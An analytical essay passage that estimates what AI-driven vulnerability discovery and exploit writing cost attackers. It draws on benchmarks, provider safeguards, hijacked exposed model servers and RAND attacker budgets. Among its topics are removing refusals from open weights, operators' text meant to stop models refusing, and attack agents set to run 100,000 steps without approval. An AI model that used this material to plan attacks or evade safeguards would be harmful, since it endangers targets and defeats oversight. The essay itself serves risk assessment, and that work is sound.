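A model can also look in the right place and still miss a flaw. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search parts of Windows for flaws without access to the source code. In 77 of the 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had looked at the same function after using no more tokens than the model that found it, but never reported a flaw there.

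Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that the public evidence doesn't make clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Companies with access to the model reported far more flaws in April and May 2026, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. In curl, a file-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

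The dispute is mostly about how much searching costs, and each company involved has a commercial interest in its answer. Fort's scan is strong evidence that an attacker can find some flaw in a large program for less than $20,000. But no one, including Fort, has shown that a $100 search would have found the OpenBSD flaw without prior knowledge of it.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Most attackers also need an exploit that uses the flaw, and here the newer models have a clearer advantage. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. If it made about as many attempts, it needed roughly one-ninetieth as many per success. If token prices fell 13-fold a year, as Emberson and Roodman estimated, they would take almost two years to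 reduce the cost per success by as much.

Fort has since narrowed his claim. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he says AISLE matches Mythos at finding and fixing flaws, but he does not claim that it matches Mythos at writing exploits.

Open-weight models have become much better at writing exploits since then. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws in real software. The agent receives a description of the flaw and has two hours to write an exploit for it, with some of the software's usual protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, and Opus 4.6 on 15.

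In November 2026, *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) also reported 157 successes, for a system of parallel agents built on the open-weight GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough because this version of the benchmark had 869 tasks and the system may have had different limits. The average cost was $20.91 per task, or at most about $116 per success. With the older GLM-5.2, the system succeeded on 79 tasks at an average of $4.80 per task attempted, or at most about $53 per success. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 129 at an average of $35.43 per task attempted, or about $239 per success.

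These figures reverse the order on Cybench, where GPT-5.5's successes cost less than those of an open-weight model with the same $2.10 limit. The setups differ too much to say why. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 ran with specialized software, and writing exploits takes much longer than solving most contest challenges.

### What 1,000 attempts cost

Each total in the table is the average cost of an attempt multiplied by 1,000. Only the OpenBSD search involved about that many attempts by one model, so the other totals are accurate only if the average cost would stay the same over a longer series. In Heelan's experiment, agents wrote exploits for a flaw in QuickJS.

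| Source | Task | Model | Cost of 1,000 attempts | Successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Contest challenges | GPT-5.5 | $360 | 941 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Contest challenges | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $420 | 864 |
| Irregular | Faulty use of encryption | Not named | $3,800 | 17 |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit* | Exploits for known flaws | GLM-5.2 | $4,800 | At least 91 |
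| AISI | Private cybersecurity tasks | Several | About $10,000 | Not given |
| Carlini and colleagues | Unknown flaws in OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Several dozen |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit* | Exploits for known flaws | GLM-5.3 | $20,900 | At least 181 |
| Heelan | Exploits for a new flaw | Claude Opus 4.5 | About $30,000 | Not given |
| Irregular | Attack through a network | Not named | $40,200 | 42 |

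The tasks differ in how much the agent already knows. A contest challenge always has a solution. The exploit-writing tasks begin with a known flaw, though it may be impossible to exploit. In the OpenBSD search, the agents did not know whether a given file contained a flaw. The limits also differ, from $2.10 a run on the contest challenges to 50 million tokens at AISI, and a higher limit makes every failed attempt more expensive.

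None of the totals includes the attacker's own time, and most leave out the computers that ran the target programs. All the totals come from organizations that already had software to run and monitor the agents. Irregular points out that an unskilled attacker without such software would pay more, while a well-equipped one might pay less.

Some tasks have no cost per success because no attempt succeeded. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents tried to turn software updates into exploits for the flaws those updates had fixed. On one class of flaws, neither Claude nor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed an exploit, and attempts cost an average of $30 with Claude and $54 with Codex.

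Even so, a series of failures puts a rough lower bound on the cost. If *n* attempts with the same chance of success all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95% confidence level. The cost per success is then probably more than a third of the money spent. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 probably costs at least $3,300 per success. If testers gave up after $2, they could conclude only that a success probably costs more than about 67 cents, so Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent on a task before they called it unsolved.

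Higher spending per attempt doesn't always help. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) examined flaws in business logic, where a program works as written but allows something that its owner's rules forbid. The main test allowed $5 and 20 minutes per attempt, so 1,000 attempts would cost at most $5,000. In 160 further runs on ten tasks with higher limits, eight runs succeeded, five of them within the original limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. Business-logic flaws are harder to check for, because the program doesn't crash.

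When Kim and colleagues searched Windows for flaws, the value of more spending depended on the model. They gave each agent up to 3 million output tokens to find as many flaws as it could in one Windows component, and automatically repeated every reported crash on a fresh machine. The 204 searches cost $53,500 and found 146 previously unknown flaws, or about $366 per flaw. That total includes searches run to compare tools, so an attacker might have found the same flaws for less.

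GPT-6 Sol found 22 flaws with its second million output tokens and 43 with its third, so its cost per flaw was probably still falling when the budget ran out. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only two more with its third million. DeepSeek had the lowest cost per flaw of the seven models, but it and the two other open-weight models found only 13 to 19 flaws each, compared with 25 to 116 for the leading closed models. An attacker who can use any flaw would get the best value from DeepSeek, but one who needs a flaw it missed would probably gain little by buying more DeepSeek tokens.

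## Where an individual can get thousands of attempts

An attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts still needs somewhere to run them. They may be able to pay a company that runs a model, either by the token or through a flat monthly subscription. They may instead run an open-weight model on a home computer or on rented GPUs, the chips that run most language models. The remaining option is to use somebody else's computer or account.

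In the table, the price for services billed by the token comes from long agent runs, and the price for home hardware depends on assumed speeds.

| Source | Cost per million tokens | Speed | Who can see the use | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service billed by the token | About 1 to 85 cents | Many attempts at once, up to the account's limit | The company running the model | Refusals, rate limits, bans, identity checks |
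| Flat subscription | Monthly fee ÷ millions of tokens used | As above, up to a cap | The company running the model | The same measures, plus the cap |
| Rented GPUs | Hourly rent ÷ millions of tokens per hour | Rises with the number of GPUs | The rental firm sees the customer and the workload, but not normally the text | Closing the account |
| Own hardware | About 7 cents to $1.39 | Whatever the card can write | Nobody outside | Little except the time it takes |
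| Stolen computing | Almost nothing | Whatever the victim's machine or account allows | The owner, and the provider if the attacker uses a paid account | The owner closing the access |

### Attempts from a company that runs the model

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) has the best price comparison for long attacks. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand such runs would cost about $85,000, $46,000 and $1,190. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed.

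A cheaper model can fail much more often and still cost less per success. One run with Opus costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If Opus succeeded in 10% of its runs, DeepSeek would cost less per success as long as it succeeded in more than 0.14% of its runs. GLM-5.2 would have to succeed in more than 5.4%.

But a low price per attempt doesn't help an attacker if the model never succeeds. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack, than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the strongest model even then. The savings are more certain on easier tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the same comparison between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

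Large services can also run many attempts at once. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, write an exploit for known flaws. The work took the model eight hours, cost $20.40 at the developer's prices and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. A thousand such runs would cost $20,400 and take 333 days one after another, or about a week with 50 running at a time. If every run needed its own 20 minutes of attention, the attacker would also need 333 hours to supervise them, and that time may be harder to find than the money.

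A flat subscription replaces the price per token with a monthly fee and a cap on use. Suppose a plan cost $200 a month and allowed 500 million tokens. A subscriber who used them all would pay 40 cents per million, and 1,000 attempts of a million tokens each would take two months and cost $400. The company can change the cap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) described sellers handing out "usage resets" as competition increased. A reset lets subscribers use more tokens, so the effective price per token can fall while the list price stays the same.

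### What a provider can do about repeated attempts

A company that runs the model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of its Cybench runs. The company can also limit how much each account uses, close accounts that misuse the model, and check who its customers are.

A rate limit slows an attack that needs many attempts but doesn't stop it. If an account could make only 20 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts would take 50 days. That would give the company more time to notice the attack, but some attackers may be willing to wait.

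Bans do more, because every attempt risks one. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of getting the account closed. Each account then has a one-in-six chance of succeeding before it is closed, so the attacker needs six accounts on average. Lower token prices don't change these odds, just as they don't on a defended network.

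The six accounts cost almost nothing if opening one takes only an email address. If the company verifies each customer's identity, the attacker needs six identities that pass, and each ban leaves a record that investigators can follow. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits.

Companies can't rely on volume to find these customers. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A thousand attempts of a million tokens each would be less than 1/40,000 of one day's traffic. The company would have to recognize the attack from the content of the requests.

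Identifying attackers is difficult because defenders send similar requests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's models. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards classified the work as an attack and blocked it, and Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A company that lowers its threshold for a ban will catch more attackers but also lose more customers who are defenders.

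A ban also covers only one company, so an attacker banned by one host of an open-weight model can use the same instructions with another host. The developer of a closed model can apply the same rules wherever it sells access.

### Beyond the provider's control

Monitoring, filtering and bans require control over access to the model, as AISI points out, so they don't work on a downloaded copy. Refusal training is the main safeguard that stays in the downloaded weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a label for versions that no longer refuse. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals in tests, and Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

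Some open-weight models rarely refuse cyberattack tasks even as released. Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but too few to affect the tests much.

When an attacker rents GPUs, the rental firm is the one outside company that can intervene. It knows who is paying, which chips they use and how busy the chips are, and it can check identities and close accounts. But the model runs inside the customer's own software, so the firm normally sees neither the instructions nor the results. A long attack may look much the same to the firm as a company's overnight data processing.

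The price per token on a rented server is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens the server generates in an hour. Suppose a server large enough for a leading open-weight model rents for $20 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its attempts. That would be 18 million tokens an hour, at $1.11 per million, so a billion tokens would take 56 hours and cost about $1,100. If the attacker kept the server only half busy, each token would cost twice as much. A company with thousands of customers can keep its chips busier and spread the expense, so renting a server is more attractive for its privacy than for its price.

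### The cost of running a model at home

The same division works for a computer the attacker owns:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of hardware and electricity ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Epoch AI priced Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, at under $2,500 in August 2025. Spread over two years of continuous use, $2,500 is about 14 cents an hour. If the computer draws 650 watts and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 11 cents, for a total of 25 cents an hour.

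If the card runs one attempt at a time and generates 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at $1.39 per million. If it runs many attempts at once and generates 1,000 tokens a second in total, it produces 3.6 million an hour, at 7 cents per million.

The difference arises because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes if each weight is compressed to 4 bits, and the RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes a second. A single attempt therefore can't go faster than about 110 tokens a second, unless the software drafts several tokens at a time or the model uses only some of its weights for each token. But each time the chip reads the weights, it can calculate the next token for 20 attempts in little more time than for one. Twenty attempts at 50 tokens a second give the total of 1,000 tokens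 a second. Both speeds are assumptions, and the actual speeds depend on the model and the software.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. Generating a million tokens for each of 1,000 attempts would take the card about 12 days and cost $69 at the higher speed, or take 231 days and cost $1,390 at the lower one. Ten cards would finish in a tenth of the time at the same cost per token, but the attacker would need $25,000 up front.

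Long agent runs are hard to combine on one card because each attempt's running record also takes up memory. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, the record normally needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. The model's weights take up 16 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for at most about 60,000 tokens of records, or 3,000 for each of 20 attempts. That is enough for a short question and answer, but an agent that added 2,000 tokens each round would run out of room in the second. Software can compress the records, and some newer models need much less space for them, but an agent on a single card may still run closer to the slow speed than the fast one.

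An agent writes far fewer tokens than a service would bill for. Suppose an agent works for 30 rounds and each round adds 2,000 tokens to its record. A service that charges for the whole record every round would bill for 930,000 tokens. Software on a home computer can keep the processed record in memory, so the model has only 60,000 new tokens to handle. If the model wrote half of them at 50 tokens a second, the writing would take ten minutes. Reading the other half would add little time, because a model can read many tokens in one pass.

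At that rate, a single card working on one attempt at a time could finish 1,000 attempts in about a week, plus the time the tools take to run. Hardware and electricity would cost about $42, or 4 cents an attempt. Someone who already owned the card for games would pay only about $18 for electricity. Buying the card for this purpose would cost $2,500 up front, though the buyer would still have a used card afterward.

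Longer tasks soon exceed what one card can do. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the ratio of billed tokens to time were the same as in the 30-round example, one such run would take more than five hours, and 1,000 runs would take more than seven months.

### Which models fit on a gaming card

Epoch AI counted models with up to 40 billion parameters (weights) as small enough for an RTX 5090. The strongest open-weight models are much larger. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, even GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of five RTX 5090s and leave no room for records. The attacker would need a more expensive machine or a rented server.

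Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card are less capable than the best models, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best of them matched the best model in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond science test. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. A week of free attempts would produce nothing if the small model could never complete the attacker's task.

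The wait may be longer for difficult work. In a 2026 talk summarized by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the closed models it matched in AISI's tests, so the card would run a model with capabilities that first appeared about two years earlier. Osman called his estimate conservative, but it is only one person's prediction.

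### How far the larger open-weight models trail

The lag is shorter for attackers who can rent a server or buy access from a host. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The difference in scores was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

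Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones on agent benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. In the previous generation, built around reasoning models, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's o1-preview. But the researchers still preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 had scored higher on their benchmarks.

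Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compared them with private tests and concluded that they understate it by almost a factor of two. If so, four months would be closer to eight. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). But private tests can overstate the lag, because testers often use outside hosts for open-weight models, and these hosts may run them badly.

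AISI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found gaps of 6 to 10 months, so the lag had shortened.

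AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because a step was beyond its hacking ability or because it couldn't sustain a long task. This distinction matters for repeated attempts because a model that often loses track of a long task may still finish occasionally, while one that lacks the knowledge for a step may never get past it.

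The lag may also have changed after AISI's tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, 6 to 7 months behind the closed models.

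Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 fit that estimate. The model completed three of the 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security reports that closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 may be less capable on unfamiliar software than on the programs used in tests. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it had reconstructed from memory. An attacker whose target runs private code would not get that help.

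But GLM-5.3 can also solve problems whose answers it could hardly have memorized. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, the model had turned newly published fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using GLM-5.3 would need hosting or a server, because the model is far too large to run on a gaming card.

### Computing that somebody else pays for

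In October 2026, Symantec described an attack agent that ran on other people's AI models. The security company had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their full instructions. The model was to find and break into new targets for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*.

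The model's owner would have paid for the processing or the tokens, and the operators would have avoided account bans because the account was not theirs. Cost is the usual reason to stop a failing run. An attacker who doesn't have to pay $40 for a failed attempt needs no spending limit and can let the agent continue until the owner notices.

Symantec recorded what the operators wanted the agent to do, but it did not record a successful attack. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings.

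Sysdig also observed an attacker in June 2026 using exposed model capacity to direct an automated hacking tool. Between March and May, three operators used decoys run by the security company Zenity to power offensive hacking tools, according to Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations*. Together with Symantec's, these cases are good evidence that attackers are trying to use stolen computing for hacking, but they don't show how often attackers succeed.

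Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Scanners find such servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy server that an internet scanning service found within three hours. Over the next month, the decoy received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of which were aimed at discovering or exploiting AI systems.

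The number of servers is a poor guide to how many useful attempts they could supply, because an attacker gets whatever model the owner has installed, at the speed of the owner's hardware. If each server generated 50 tokens a second, 20 of them would match the faster speed assumed for the gaming card and would take 12 days to generate a billion tokens. During that time, some owners would probably switch off their machines or close the access, and the attacker would have to find replacements.

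A stolen key to a paid account can give access to a stronger closed model, but the provider's safeguards still apply. The provider can refuse requests, notice the misuse and cancel the key, although the ban falls on the victim whose key was stolen. The instructions Symantec captured included text meant to stop commercial models from refusing, which suggests refusals had been hindering the operators.

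Attackers who steal attempts through an exposed server also lose the secrecy of running a model at home, because they can't be sure who is reading their instructions. Symantec's decoy captured the full list of about 74 tools that the operators had given their agent.

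## What attackers can afford, and whether money holds them back

An attacker budget is the money, hardware, time and skill that a given kind of attacker can put into one attack. The money ranges from a few hundred dollars to what a state can spend, so whether 1,000 attempts are affordable depends on the attacker.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the American research institute RAND, sorts attacks into five levels and gives each a maximum budget. They wanted to work out how well a developer must guard a model's weights against theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later used five levels of attacker capacity in the same way for protecting research ideas. The levels describe operations rather than people, so a skilled gang's few days of work on a minor target count as a low-level attack.

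The last three columns divide each budget by the price of an attempt.

| Level | Comparable effort | Budget up to | Attempts at 40 cents | At $10 | At $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with general security skills, several days | $1,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 33 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One person with such skills, several weeks | $10,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 2.5 million | 100,000 | 33,000 |
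| 4. Routine work of leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | 25 million | 1 million | 333,000 |
| 5. Top priorities of the strongest agencies | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | 2.5 billion | 100 million | 33 million |

A run cost roughly 40 cents on the hacking-contest challenges and an average of $10 at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens. Heelan paid about $30 for each exploit-writing run with Claude Opus 4.5. The numbers of attempts in the table are upper limits, because they are calculated as if the entire budget went to tokens, while RAND's budgets cover the whole operation.

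If a model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, an amateur with $1,000 has a 3% chance of at least one success at $30 an attempt. The chance rises to 10% at $10 an attempt and 92% at 40 cents. For a professional with $10,000, the chance is 28% at $30, 63% at $10, and nearly 100% at 40 cents. Even at $30 an attempt, a crime syndicate can reach a 95% chance for about $90,000, which is 9% of its budget.

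For a task of this difficulty, price holds back only attackers at the two lowest levels, but it also holds back richer attackers on much harder tasks. If one attempt in a million succeeds and each attempt costs $30, a 95% chance of at least one success costs $90 million, which only attackers at the highest level can afford. If the price per attempt fell 20-fold, the same chance would cost $4.5 million, which is within the budget of a routine state operation.

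### What $36 of computing bought

Most attackers would try to improve their agent, and dividing a budget by the price of an attempt doesn't account for that. Wei and colleagues studied how much a hacking agent could improve on a fixed budget of 8 GPU hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip. That cost less than $36 at Amazon's rental price of about $4.50 per GPU hour.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and its main test was 36 challenges from a hacking contest for high school students. Another 54 challenges from the same contest were used for practice. The imagined attacker had no expert help and no stronger model to learn from. The only feedback was whether the agent had found the hidden string that proves a challenge has been solved.

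The researchers tried five changes. Three use computing during the attack, and the other two, training the model and redesigning the workflow, use it beforehand.

| Change | How it works | What 8 GPU hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Start afresh after each failure | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Longer attempts | Let each run continue for more rounds | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Rewritten instructions | The model reads its last failure and writes advice for the next attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
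| Self-training | Train the model on its own successful runs | Training, then up to 3 attempts |
| Redesigned workflow | The model proposes new ways to organize the agent and keeps what works best on the practice set | A few redesigns, then up to 3 attempts |

The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test challenges with one attempt each. The best use of 8 GPU hours raised that rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. Rewriting the instructions gave the largest gain, although it allowed fewer than half as many attempts as plain repetition on the same budget. Each rewrite takes only one extra step of inference. Because rewriting changes the chance of success from one attempt to the next, the usual formula for *k* attempts no longer applies.

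A budget of 8 GPU hours allowed either 33 short attempts or 5 long ones, but not at every challenge. One pass over all 36 test challenges took about 1.1 GPU hours, or 14 cents per challenge, and 33 full passes would have taken about 37 GPU hours. They fit into 8 only because the agent skipped challenges it had already solved. Later passes therefore consisted almost entirely of hard challenges, where a failing run used every round it had, and 50 rounds took far more GPU time than 20. More attempts and longer attempts both helped, with diminishing returns. Long runs often got stuck repeating the same command, and some exceeded the amount of text the model could read.

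An attacker who gets only one try at a target has to spend the money on preparation. Wei and colleagues suggest that the attacker could study the target first, build a practice version and improve the agent on that. Letting the agent run longer helped only up to 40 rounds, at a cost of about $11 for the test set. Self-training took 7.1 GPU hours, or about $32, including the final test. An attacker would pay for the training once, so across 100 similar targets it would cost less than 32 cents per target.

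The training used only 33 successful runs and still improved the agent on challenges it had not practiced. But longer training made the model's attempts more alike. After ten passes through the training data, its first attempt on the practice set was better, but its results over many attempts were worse. An attacker who trains a model for targets that allow only one attempt may therefore make it worse at attacks that rely on many.

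Thirty-six dollars is under 4% of an amateur's budget, and the result is good evidence that testing only the unimproved agent understates what an amateur can get from it. It is little evidence about tasks with one success in 1,000 attempts, since the agent could already solve most of the challenges. The result also leaves out the work of setting everything up. Wei and colleagues argue that the methods could help unsophisticated attackers because they need no expert knowledge of hacking, but using them still takes someone with the expertise to run a model on four H100s and train it on 16.

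### When an attack comes within reach

If the price of a campaign falls by the same factor each year, the wait until an attacker can afford it is

years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly price factor)

The yearly price factor is how many times cheaper the same thing becomes in a year. The future cost is today's cost divided by this factor once for every year. The formula comes from setting that cost equal to the budget and solving for the number of years.

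Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. For a campaign of that size to cost $1,000, prices would have to fall 20-fold. At a rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 1.17 years (ln 20 / ln 13 ≈ 3.0 / 2.56).

| Yearly fall in price | Wait for a $10,000 budget | Wait for a $1,000 budget | Whose wait it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 3 months | 14 months | An attacker who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job |
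| 5-fold | 5 months | 22 months | The same attacker, for a capability that is already about two years old |
| 40% (0.51 in logarithms) | 16 months | Almost 6 years | A buyer who pays the average market price for a given capability |
| 7% (0.07 in logarithms) | 10 years | 43 years | An attacker who stays with one hosted model at its posted price |

The two fast rates are the right ones for estimating when an amateur could carry out this kind of attack. If the question is when this particular hosted model would become dangerous at its current level of skill, the slowest rate applies, and at that rate it would take roughly forever.

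Prices fall even faster for brand-new capabilities. Emberson and Roodman's figure for a score that a model has only just reached corresponds to a 75-fold drop in price per year. If that rate lasted, the amateur would wait about eight months.

A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know how much the cost of running the same model on private hardware falls each year, but nobody has measured this. If the cost halved every year, the $20,000 campaign would cost $1,000 after a little over four years.

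Because the formula uses logarithms, errors in the starting cost matter much less when prices fall quickly than when they fall slowly. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs about three times the average cost, which raises the starting cost to $60,000. That delays the date by five months if prices fall 13-fold a year, and by 16 years at the slowest rate. At 13-fold a year, even a tenfold error in today's cost shifts the date by less than a year.

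Some attackers don't have to wait for prices to fall. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* describes an underground service that claims to sell access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price, using accounts filled with free credits. At those rates, the $20,000 campaign would cost $1,000 to $3,000 today. Buyers have to trust the seller, whose system can record everything they send.

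### Costs that do not fall with the price of tokens

The formula treats the whole campaign as tokens. If the attacker also has to pay a fixed amount, *F*, that gets no cheaper, only the rest of the budget is available for attempts:

years = ln(token cost today ÷ (budget − F)) ÷ ln(yearly price factor)

If token prices fall 13-fold a year, $500 of fixed costs lengthens amateurs' wait before they can afford the attack from 14 months to 17. Fixed costs of $1,000 would take their whole budget, so they could never afford the attack, however cheap tokens became.

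The fixed costs differ a lot between attacks. An attacker has to find out which victims run the vulnerable software and which of them are worth attacking. Someone has to keep the agents running and deal with the ones that get stuck. An intrusion over the internet needs servers and accounts that can't be traced to their owner. RAND therefore includes infrastructure as well as money in its definitions, with no infrastructure at the lowest level and a great deal at the middle one. A thief makes no money from stolen data until somebody pays for it, and a ransom has to pass through people who take a share and may talk to the police.

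Suppose a profit-seeking attacker spends $20,000 on tokens, $5,000 on servers and accounts, and 200 hours of work worth $50 an hour, for a total of $35,000. If token prices fall 13-fold each year, the total drops to about $16,500 after the first year, a saving of more than $18,000. The second year saves only about $1,400 more. After that, cheaper tokens hardly matter, and the attacker would gain more from an agent that needs less supervision.

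The risk of arrest can outweigh the expense of an attack. Someone who would pay $500,000 to avoid prison, and faces a 2% chance of it with each attack, bears an expected cost of $10,000 per attack. Attempts against a private copy of the target don't add to that risk, but each attempt against the live target may add a little.

A further objection is that criminals already have cheaper methods. A gang that can get into a company with a stolen password has no reason to pay for 1,000 attempts at writing an exploit. Criminals also seem able to carry out the later part of an intrusion quickly without AI. Wei and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike for "breakout time", which is how long criminals take to spread from the first machine they control. In 2024 the average was 48 minutes, and the fastest was 51 seconds.

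This objection changes which number belongs in the formula. An attacker will use repeated AI attempts only when they cost less than the best alternative, however large the attacker's budget. If equally good access costs $2,000 by other means, even a gang with $1 million has no reason to run a $20,000 campaign. With AI prices falling 13-fold a year, the campaign would take about 11 months to become as cheap as the alternative. I think the objection is strong for ordinary companies with ordinary weaknesses. It is much weaker for targets that have closed the cheap routes, which are also the kind that attackers have had to pay experts to attack.

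### Buying skill with tokens

Premise 5 is that money held the attacker back. For many attackers, the main obstacle has been skill, which a person with $1,000 could not buy because the few people who have it charge far more or refuse to help. If a model can supply that skill, money becomes the obstacle, and the price of tokens starts to matter.

Three security researchers made roughly this claim after breaking into OpenAI. According to their account, Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they combined two flaws on July 25, 2026, took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's internal code. They proved their access by submitting a harmless change, then stopped. They went from the first discovery to the internal code in less than 72 hours, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. The story became widely known in September, when the Wall Street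 Journal reported it.

TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* quotes the researchers as saying that they spent under $3,000 on tokens for a two-month, three-person project that covered companies such as Slack, Zoom and Meta as well as OpenAI. The press often attached that price to the OpenAI break-in, which is misleading because that part must have cost less. The researchers estimated that it took a few days of an agent's work and "just a few hours of human time".

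The labor probably cost far more than the tokens. If all three had worked full time for the two months, they would have put in about 1,000 hours. That time would be worth $20,000 at $20 an hour, almost seven times the largest possible token bill, and $150,000 at $150 an hour. They may well have worked less, since the agent did much of the job.

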